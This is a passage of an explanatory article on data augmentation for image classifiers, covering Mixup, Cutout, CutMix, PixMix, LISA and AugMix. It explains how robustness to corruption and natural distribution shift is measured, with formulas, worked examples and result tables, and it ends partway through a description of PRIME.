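# Data augmentation for robustness to natural distribution shift

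## What is data augmentation, and how is robustness to natural shift measured?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its data. For example, someone training a network to recognise cats may shift each photograph by a few pixels, mirror it or crop it, and keep the label "cat" on every version. This gives the network more varied images than the original photographs. Practitioners also augment sound and text. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) traces the idea back at least to 1992, when Henry Baird built a generator that turned clean images into degraded ones.

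Augmentation often raises accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. Many researchers hope it also prepares a model for conditions missing from the training data, such as a new camera, hospital or country. This second benefit is harder to predict and measure. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) states that it is often unclear how, why and when augmentation works for given data.

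### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Over n training examples X₁ to Xₙ, each an input with its label, the objective is

$$R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,X_i).$$

With augmentation, the average also runs over random edits g, which come from some distribution Q:

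$$\bar R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,gX_i)\big].$$

Suppose Q contains two edits, "leave alone" and "mirror", each with probability one half. The loss for one cat photograph is then the mean of the loss on the photograph and the loss on its mirror image. The designer chooses Q. The rule that sets which edits to apply, how often and how strongly is called a policy.

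An image can have thousands of possible crops, so training programs don't compute the full average. At each step, the program picks a small batch of examples, draws one random edit for each, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the edited batch. Chen and colleagues show that each step follows, on average, the gradient of the second formula, so this procedure still minimises the augmented objective. Drawing new edits at every step may also be unnecessary. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, prove that under certain regularity conditions a fixed random sample of edits, drawn once before training, can replace the whole set. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible edits.

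### The assumption that the label survives

Data augmentation assumes that the edit leaves the label correct. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition that an edited example, including its label, should be about as likely to occur as the original. They prove that averaging over edits reduces the variance of what the model learns when the two are exactly equally likely. If they are only roughly so, the averaging also introduces a bias, and augmentation may do more harm than good.

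The assumption that every edit preserves the label of every example often fails in practice. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) calls it unrealistic and proposes the weaker assumption that edits rarely turn one class into another but may ruin an example entirely.

Even cropping, a routine edit, can change which label is correct for an image. The standard version cuts out a random window, sometimes as small as 8% of the picture, and stretches it to full size. A hard crop of a car may show only a wheel, and "wheel" can be a separate class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that a network trained this way learns to predict "car" for images of wheels. Earlier studies had reported that strong cropping raised average accuracy but cut accuracy on some classes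 by as much as 20%. Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of that loss to ambiguous labels. On the 50 worst-hit classes, accuracy fell by 5% under the original labels, but by only 1% when they accepted any correct label for an image. Still, 37 classes lost more than 4% even under the looser scoring, so some of the damage was real.

### Natural shift and simulated corruption

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it later processes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds. A natural shift arises in unmodified real data. A simulated corruption, which they call "synthetic", is a change software makes to existing test images, such as added noise, blur or artificial fog.

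Simulated corruptions are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, can adjust the strength, and can compare each corrupted image with its original. In natural shifts, lighting, backgrounds and the objects themselves may all change together. The distinction matters because Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer of robustness between the two in most cases.

Natural shifts differ among themselves too. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is one source with its own conditions, such as one hospital or one camera:

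$$P=\sum_{d} q_d\,P_d.$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of data from domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share. If a model is trained on some hospitals and used in another, the new hospital is a domain whose share in training was zero. Robustness in this case is usually measured by average performance on the new domains. A filter for toxic comments may be applied only to demographic groups that were in its training data, but in different proportions. Its robustness is usually measured by performance on the group on which it performs worst.

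Five test collections recur throughout this literature. Four of them build on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

- ImageNet-C tests simulated corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset.
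- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered them by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that crowdworkers took in their own homes, with random instructions on background, rotation and viewpoint. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, covered 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet, and deliberately supplied no training set.
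- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected exactly the sort of picture that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out.
- WILDS, from Koh and colleagues, brings together ten datasets with shifts from practice, among them tumour slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different camera traps, and product reviews by different users.

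The size of a drop on these sets depends partly on how researchers chose the images and ran the models. Recht and colleagues saw ImageNet models lose 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, but they could almost remove the loss by keeping only the easiest candidate photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate of 3.6%, after a correction for statistical bias in how the set was built. Barbu and colleagues reported a drop of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, but they had run recognition models on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object alone, according to the reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after correction.

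ImageNet-C is a weaker test of augmentation because anyone can train on the same corruptions it uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to disclose it, though they allow other distortions and standard cropping and mirroring. The distinction is hard to enforce because a "different" noise may still resemble a tested one. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, describe a companion set, ImageNet-C-bar, with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals.

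### Mean corruption error

Scores on ImageNet-C usually take the form of a mean corruption error, or mCE, for which lower is better. The calculation starts from $E_{s,c}$, the share of images that a model f gets wrong under corruption c at strength s. For each corruption one adds up the errors at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

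If a model misclassifies 40% of foggy images, averaged over the five strengths, and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 40/80, reported as 50. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this figure over 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps harder corruptions from dominating the mean, since fog, for example, hides objects more often than a change in brightness does.

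AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became widely used in this research. On clean images, the error rates were 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 therefore made about 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean images, but 77% as many on corrupted ones. A more accurate classifier gets a lower mCE even if corruption adds just as many errors as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, and ResNet did no better than AlexNet on that measure.

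Published scores are not always comparable. For example, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions (the 15 standard ones and four extras) without dividing by AlexNet's error.

### Effective and relative robustness

Natural shifts raise the same difficulty, since a model that does better on ordinary test data tends to do better on shifted data as well. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

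Their remedy is to ask how well a model does compared with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

To obtain β, Taori and colleagues fit a line, on rescaled axes, through the results of 78 ImageNet models trained with no special attention to robustness. A simpler line serves for a worked example. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. At 80% this line predicts 68.6%, so the first model, with 75%, has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. At 90% it predicts 79.7%, and the second model, with 76%, comes out at −3.7. (No model in their study went above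 83%, so the second prediction stretches the line past its data.)

Effective robustness can mislead when it stands alone. Imagine that the first model is the second one retrained with some new augmentation. Effective robustness has risen by about ten points, but accuracy on the shifted data has gone down from 76% to 75%, and whoever has to use the model on those data is slightly worse off. To catch such cases Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy between the original model f and the altered model f′:

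$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

In the imagined case τ is −1. They count an intervention as useful only if both numbers are positive.

### Two early experiments on unseen distortions

Training on a distortion nearly always helps with that distortion. Two experiments from the 2010s tested whether it also helps with a different one. Both used only simulated corruptions and networks that are now outdated.

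In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, for three more passes through the data with blurred images mixed in. They simulated defocus with discs of various radii, a moving subject with straight streaks, and camera shake with irregular paths. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses.

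| Test images | Original network | Further training on sharp + defocus (radii 2–8) | Further training on sharp + camera shake | Further training on defocus radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to camera shake and barely reduced accuracy on sharp images, but it slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, whereas a straight streak removes it in one. Training on camera shake, which follows varied paths, improved accuracy on both of the other blurs. As the last column shows, a network trained only on one heavy blur could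 barely recognise sharp photographs.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported a bleaker result in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on 16 broad classes such as dog, car and chair, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Some of the networks were trained on a single type of distortion, and each of these beat human observers on that distortion when the humans saw each image for 200 milliseconds. On other distortions, the training helped a little in a few cases and hurt in others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Training on uniform noise also failed to transfer to salt-and-pepper noise, although people hardly see a difference between the two.

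Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight image conditions at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on the conditions they were trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained specifically on it scored above 70%. Pairing uniform noise with one other distortion seemed to help somewhat, but those networks had trained for twice as long, which may account for most of the gain.

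The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because one allows five guesses among 1,000 classes and the other allows one guess among 16. VGG-16 could also recognize blurred images fairly well from the start, while the networks of Geirhos and colleagues had to learn everything from their distorted training set. Still, how similar two distortions look to people was clearly a poor predictor of whether training on one would help with the other.

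The gap in robustness between humans and machines narrowed quickly. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) discusses an earlier repeat of the comparison, which tested 52 networks, the newest from 2021, on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, and two surpassed it on an aggregate score. Differences in architecture and training method appeared to have little systematic effect.

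## Does mixing two training images help on shifted data?

Mixing combines two photographs, usually of different things, and in most versions combines their labels too. Cropping, blurring and adding noise instead change one photograph and keep its label. Researchers introduced mixing to raise clean accuracy. Whether it also helps on shifted data depends on how the images are combined and paired.

### Mixup, Cutout and CutMix

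Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed taking a weighted average of two random training images and the same weighted average of their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Suppose the first image shows a cat, the second a dog, and the weight λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The mixed image looks like a double exposure, and its label is 70% cat and 30% dog. The network gets the lowest loss by predicting those proportions.

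The program draws each new λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. At α = 1, all weights are equally likely. At smaller values of α, most weights fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the mixture. On ImageNet, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues got gains with α between 0.1 and 0.4, but networks trained with large values fit the training data poorly. With α = 0.2 and 200 passes through the data, the error of a ResNet-50 fell from 23.6% to 22.1%. Mixing only images of the same class did not produce these gains.

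In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) blanked out a square at a random place in each training image and left the label unchanged. Cutout uses no second image. They wanted to prepare networks for partly hidden objects and make them use the whole image instead of a few telling details. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, they used a 16 × 16 square that could extend past the image's edge. The error of an 18-layer ResNet fell from 4.7% to 4.0%.

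*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces part of one training image with a patch from another. It draws λ as in Mixup and cuts a patch whose sides are √(1−λ) times those of the image. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and λ = 0.75, the patch measures 112 × 112, a quarter of the area. If the patch comes from a cat photograph and the rest shows a dog, the label is 75% dog and 25% cat. The label depends only on area, so it is the same whether the patch shows the cat's face or just a piece of sofa. Proportional labels still help considerably. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, CutMix reduced the error from 16.5% to 14.5%, but only to 15.9% when each composite carried just the label of its larger part.

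Cutout, Mixup and CutMix all raised clean accuracy on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues measured an error of 23.7% for a standard ResNet-50, which fell to 22.9% with Cutout, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix.

### Results on simulated corruption

Yun and colleagues also described CutMix as improving robustness to corrupted inputs. Their tests covered partly blanked images, mixtures of two images, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to fool the network. They did not test noise, blur or fog. Cutout and CutMix helped considerably when part of the image was missing, which is close to what Cutout simulates in training.

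Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) ran that comparison in *AugMix* while evaluating their own method, which blends several edited copies of one image. The table gives error rates averaged over four network designs. The corruption figures are plain averages, not divided by AlexNet's error.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (crop and mirror) | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
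| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 55.5% |

Mixup reduced the CIFAR-10-C error on all four networks. CutMix increased it on all four and Cutout increased it on three, although both had lower average error on clean images.

The likely reason is that Cutout and CutMix change which parts of an object the network sees, but leave the visible parts sharp and clean. The network can therefore still rely on fine texture, which noise and blur destroy. One measurement supports this for Cutout. When Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the test images, one at a time, fine patterns pushed the standard network's error above 80%, and the Cutout network was similarly fragile. The patch's contents also matter. On ImageNet, a variant that fills the patch with random noise lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 74.3, though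 clean error rose slightly.

Mixup changes every pixel. It weakens the contrast of each image and overlays detail from another, so the network has to recognise objects despite the interference. This could plausibly explain mixup's advantage, but the comparison did not isolate the cause.

### When a mixture looks like a third class

Mixup has its own labelling problem. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, showed that an equal mixture of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" can look like an "8". Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", while the real eights in the training set are labelled "8". Guo et al. call this manifold intrusion, because the mixture falls within the "manifold", the set of all valid images, but has the wrong label.

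*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a numerical example of the conflict. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, with target values 1, 0 and 1. The curve x² fits them perfectly. An equal mixture of −1 and 1 lies at 0 and has the target 1, because both inputs have that target, but the real example at 0 has the target 0. No curve can pass through both points, and training with Mixup reaches a different solution from ordinary training. *GenLabel* (2022) gives a similar three-point example for classification, where the conflict moves the best boundary between two classes away from the midpoint.

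Guo and colleagues prove that when a mixture of two classes coincides with a valid image, the mixed label must conflict with that image's true label. They argue that this conflict, called intrusion, causes underfitting. Their method, AdaMixUp, trains an additional network to learn which mixing weights avoid it for a given pair of images. More mixing is also not always better. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, one network's CIFAR-10-C error was 13.3%, compared with 11.2% for AugMix alone. They suggested intrusion as a possible cause but did not test it.

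### Mixup as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that Mixup acts approximately as one. They expanded the Mixup loss around each training image and obtained the ordinary loss plus three extra terms:

$$L^{\text{mix}}\approx L^{\text{std}}+R_1+R_2+R_3.$$

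The first and third terms involve the slope and the curvature of the model's output. The second is the easiest to interpret:

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here f is the model's output, ∇f is its gradient, r is another training image drawn at random, and h″ is a factor that depends on the loss and is positive for the usual logistic loss. The squared term is large when the output changes steeply from one training image towards another, so minimising it flattens the model in those directions. The penalty's strength depends on α because the expectation is taken over a reweighted Beta distribution. It is 1/6 for α = 1 and 1/14 for α = 0.2, which fits the finding that large α causes underfitting.

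*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) derives a related description in a different way, rewriting Mixup as ordinary training on modified examples with random noise added to inputs and labels.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then connect the penalty to adversarial examples. For logistic regression, they prove that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under the worst small change to each input, so reducing the approximate Mixup loss also limits this adversarial loss. The proof assumes, roughly, that the model already classifies its training data correctly. A similar result holds for some neural networks.

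The guarantee covers only small changes, and in experiments Mixup helped against a weak attack but not a stronger one. Against a simple one-step attack on ImageNet, Yun and colleagues measured 24.4% accuracy with Mixup and 8.2% without it. Against a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 93.3% with Mixup and 91.3% without it. A new hospital or camera can change an image a great deal, and in directions in which the training images hardly vary. The penalty does not constrain the slope in those directions.

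Mixup can also fail to minimise the ordinary training loss. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which this happens, but proves that it does not happen under mild conditions. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns that training with Mixup for too long may make a model generalise worse.

### PixMix: mixing with pictures that have no class

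If the second picture belongs to no class, there is no second label to get wrong. PixMix uses 14,230 fractals, which are intricate computer-made patterns, and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite particular units of a neural network. The procedure runs as follows:

1. With probability one half, apply a simple edit such as a rotation to the training image.
2. Choose at random how many rounds of mixing to do, from none to four.
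3. In each round, blend in either a freshly edited copy of the original or a picture from the collection, by addition or by multiplication.
4. Keep the original label.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on ImageNet with each method. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Clean error | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-C-bar error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
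| Standard | 23.9% | 78.2 | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Cutout | 22.6% | 76.9 | 60.2% | 64.8% |
| Mixup | 22.7% | 72.7 | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| CutMix | 22.9% | 77.8 | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 44.3% | 60.1% |

PixMix did best throughout, tying with Cutout on clean images. But it lowered error by 16.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar and by only 3.7 on ImageNet-R, the only shifted test set whose images were not corrupted by software. Mixup lowered ImageNet-R error by 1.5 points, little more than its gain on clean images. Cutout and CutMix reduced error on ordinary photographs but increased it on ImageNet-R's paintings, toys and embroideries. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles, which comes closer to simulating this shift, lowered ImageNet-R error to 58.5% but raised clean error to 25.4%.

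The fractals contribute to PixMix's benefit, but most of it comes from the mixing procedure itself. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 50.0% with standard training and 30.5% with PixMix. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues replaced their mixing images with 300,000 ordinary photographs from the web, the error was 34.5%, and with simple computer-generated squares it was 36.2%.

Later work has changed which images are mixed in and where. *MoireDB* (2025) points out that some of the fractal art is copyrighted, which makes commercial use doubtful, and offers interference patterns generated by formula instead. *S²-FracMix* (2026) blends fractals only into the regions that matter most to the network's prediction. It reports a classification error of 19.8%, against 22.6% for PixMix, and better results on all five of PixMix's safety measures. Those measures include corruption and adversarial examples, but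 not accuracy under a natural shift.

### LISA: choosing which images to mix

Mixing randomly paired images can preserve a shortcut that fails on new data. Suppose most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land. Mixing a typical waterbird image with a typical landbird image at λ = 0.7 gives a background that is 70% water and a label that is 70% waterbird, so the background still predicts the label perfectly.

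Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed a method called LISA that restricts the pairs in one of two ways:

- **Same label, different domain.** A waterbird on water meets a waterbird on land. The background changes and the label stays "waterbird".
- **Same domain, different label.** A waterbird on water meets a landbird on water. The label changes and the background stays the same.

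Both of LISA's ways of pairing images make the background an unreliable predictor of the label. On the Waterbirds test, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 63.7% with standard training, 56.2% with unrestricted mixing and 89.2% with LISA. Much of that gain is possible without mixing, though, since giving rare combinations more weight in training reached 88.0%.

Yao and colleagues also tested five natural shifts with new test domains. The results for four of them are below, reported as average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, or accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

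| Test data | Standard | Unrestricted mixing | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst group | 32.8% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches, average | 29.9% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Reviews by new customers, tenth percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Photographs with new backgrounds, worst group | 52.1% | 51.3% | 54.2% |

Unrestricted mixing helped on the satellite images and hurt on three other datasets. On the fifth, tumour slides from a new hospital, its small lead was well within the variation between training runs. LISA had the highest average on all five, but in the table it beat standard training by only one to three points.

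The reason for these gains is less clear than the waterbird example suggests. On the satellite, cell and hospital images, Yao and colleagues ignored the domains and mixed any two images with the same label, because this worked best. They suggest that label and domain were only weakly linked in those sets, so there was less of a shortcut to remove. Mixing only images that shared both label and domain did worse than standard training on the cell images, at 24.4%, so some variety of domains seems to matter. Same-label mixing had failed to deliver Mixup's gains on clean data, so clean accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing it. In further tests without a spurious link between domain and label, unrestricted mixing beat LISA.

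Tests of this kind are unusual in research on mixing. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 70 methods, and its list of commonly used benchmarks includes ImageNet-C and its CIFAR counterpart but not ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or WILDS. The networks in the comparisons above are also small and old by the standards of 2026. A more recent comparison, *MediAug* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested six methods on brain scans and retinal photographs, but measured accuracy within each collection rather than on images from a new hospital. Even without that shift, the best method depended on the disease and the network. For brain tumours, Mixup came first with a ResNet-50, and SnapMix, a relative of CutMix, came first with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. For eye diseases, two other methods came first.

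## How does combining random simple edits work, as in AugMix?

AugMix blends several edited copies of one photograph and keeps its label. Mixup and CutMix, by contrast, combine two photographs, which can leave the right label in doubt. AugMix uses simple edits, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways, or posterising it, which reduces the number of colour levels. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted edits varied enough that a network could not just memorise them, but not so strong that they destroyed the picture.

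### Building an AugMix image

For each photograph, the program works as follows:

1. It makes three edited copies. Each starts from the original and passes through a "chain" of one, two or three random edits. The strengths are random too, so a rotation may be 2° in one copy and −15° in another.
2. It draws three weights that add up to one and averages the copies with them. The weights come from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, which makes every such set of weights equally likely.
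3. It draws one more weight, m, evenly from 0 to 1 (a Beta(1, 1) distribution) and blends the average with the original.

If x is the original, $c_i$ the i-th chain and $w_i$ its weight, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the original and 180, 60 and 120 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies average 132. If m is 0.6, the final brightness is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 132, or about 173.

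Earlier methods sought variety by applying more edits in a row. In a long chain each edit acts on an already damaged picture. A rotation may push part of a dog out of the frame, a shift may remove more of it, and posterising may then flatten the fur that remains. AugMix keeps the chains short and gets its variety from the many ways of combining them. Subtracting the original from both sides of the formula shows why the picture stays recognisable:

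$$x_{\text{augmix}}-x=(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\big(c_i(x)-x\big).$$

The weights add up to one, so the final image differs from the original by at most (1 − m) times as much as the most heavily altered copy does. On average m is one half. Occasionally m is close to 0 and one chain has nearly all the weight, but even then the image has gone through only three edits.

The choice of edits still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour edit that makes a bird look like another species. They also removed edits that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They started with the edits used by AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for a good augmentation policy, and dropped changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, as well as Cutout. They also used no noise or blur.

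### The consistency loss

The program makes two different AugMix versions of each photograph, and the network predicts class probabilities for both versions and for the original. The training loss is

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}},p_1,p_2),$$

where y is the label, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three predictions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original photograph. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if the three predictions agree and grows as they move apart. To compute it, one takes the mean prediction M and averages each prediction's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from M:

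$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for the edited versions. The mean is (0.7, 0.3). The first prediction's divergence from it is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.116.$$

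The second prediction equals the mean, so its divergence is 0, and the third's divergence is about 0.087. The average of the three divergences is about 0.068 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

This penalty can outweigh the ordinary loss. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a variant of AugMix, sets λ to 10 for small images. At that weight, the penalty in the example adds 0.68 to the loss. If the animal is a cat, the ordinary loss on the original is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so the network can reduce its total loss more by making its predictions agree than by raising the probability it gives to "cat".

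The Jensen-Shannon divergence also has an upper limit, which for three predictions is ln 3, or about 1.1. A plain KL divergence has no limit, so a single badly distorted image could dominate a training step. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with only one edited version worked less well than using two, and that adding a third helped little.

### What each part contributes

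Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately on a Wide ResNet, a version of ResNet with more channels in each layer. The table gives error rates.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains + consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains + consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

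On CIFAR-10-C, random chains of edits alone reduced error by 9.9 percentage points. Blending the chains reduced it by another 3.9 points and the consistency loss by another 1.9, for a total of 15.7. On CIFAR-100-C, the consistency loss helped as much as blending. The full method also worked on the three other networks tested. Averaged over all four networks, it reduced CIFAR-10-C error from 29.0% to 12.5%, while clean error fell from 5.4% to 5.1%.

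Random chains were less effective on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, they lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 76.1, while the full AugMix method lowered it to 68.4. AutoAugment's searched policy, without the overlapping edits, lowered it to 72.7. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the AugMix and AutoAugment networks for 180 passes through the data, so longer training may account for part of their lead over random chains.

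AugMix improved the score on all 15 corruptions. Contrast improved most, from 79 to 58 (lower is better), followed by motion blur, from 84 to 66. Neither corruption was among the training edits. One possible reason for these gains is that averaging several shifted or rotated copies smears edges and weakens contrast, so a blend can resemble a corruption that none of its edits simulates.

### Clean accuracy and calibration

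AugMix also reduced the ResNet-50's clean error on ImageNet from 23.9% to 22.4%, but this benefit has not been consistent. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 for 90 passes, AugMix lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 68.1%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points on ImageNet, the smallest drop among five augmentation methods, and rose by more than five points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A small network may lack the capacity to learn both the ordinary photographs and their many variants, but none of these experiments isolated that cause.

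Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated network is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. If C is the confidence, the root-mean-square calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(P(\text{correct}\mid C)-C)^2\big]}.$$

With standard training, the calibration error averaged over the four networks was 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 23.0% on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. AugMix reduced these errors to 3.6% and 8.5%. Mixup reduced the error on corrupted images to 11.4% but raised it on clean images to 13.9%. Better calibration on corrupted images is useful because a user can set aside low-confidence predictions for a person to check.

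AugMix also made predictions steadier. One test uses short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by becoming brighter, and measures how often the predicted class changes between consecutive frames. On CIFAR-10 images, the class changed 4.3% of the time with standard training and 1.6% with AugMix. The consistency loss directly penalises this kind of disagreement.

### PRIME: broader families of edits

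AugMix depends on a short list of edits that people happened to have available. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, replaced the list with three mathematical families of random changes:

- **Frequency.** The program filters the image with a small grid of random numbers added to a filter that leaves the image unchanged. This strengthens some patterns of detail and weakens others.
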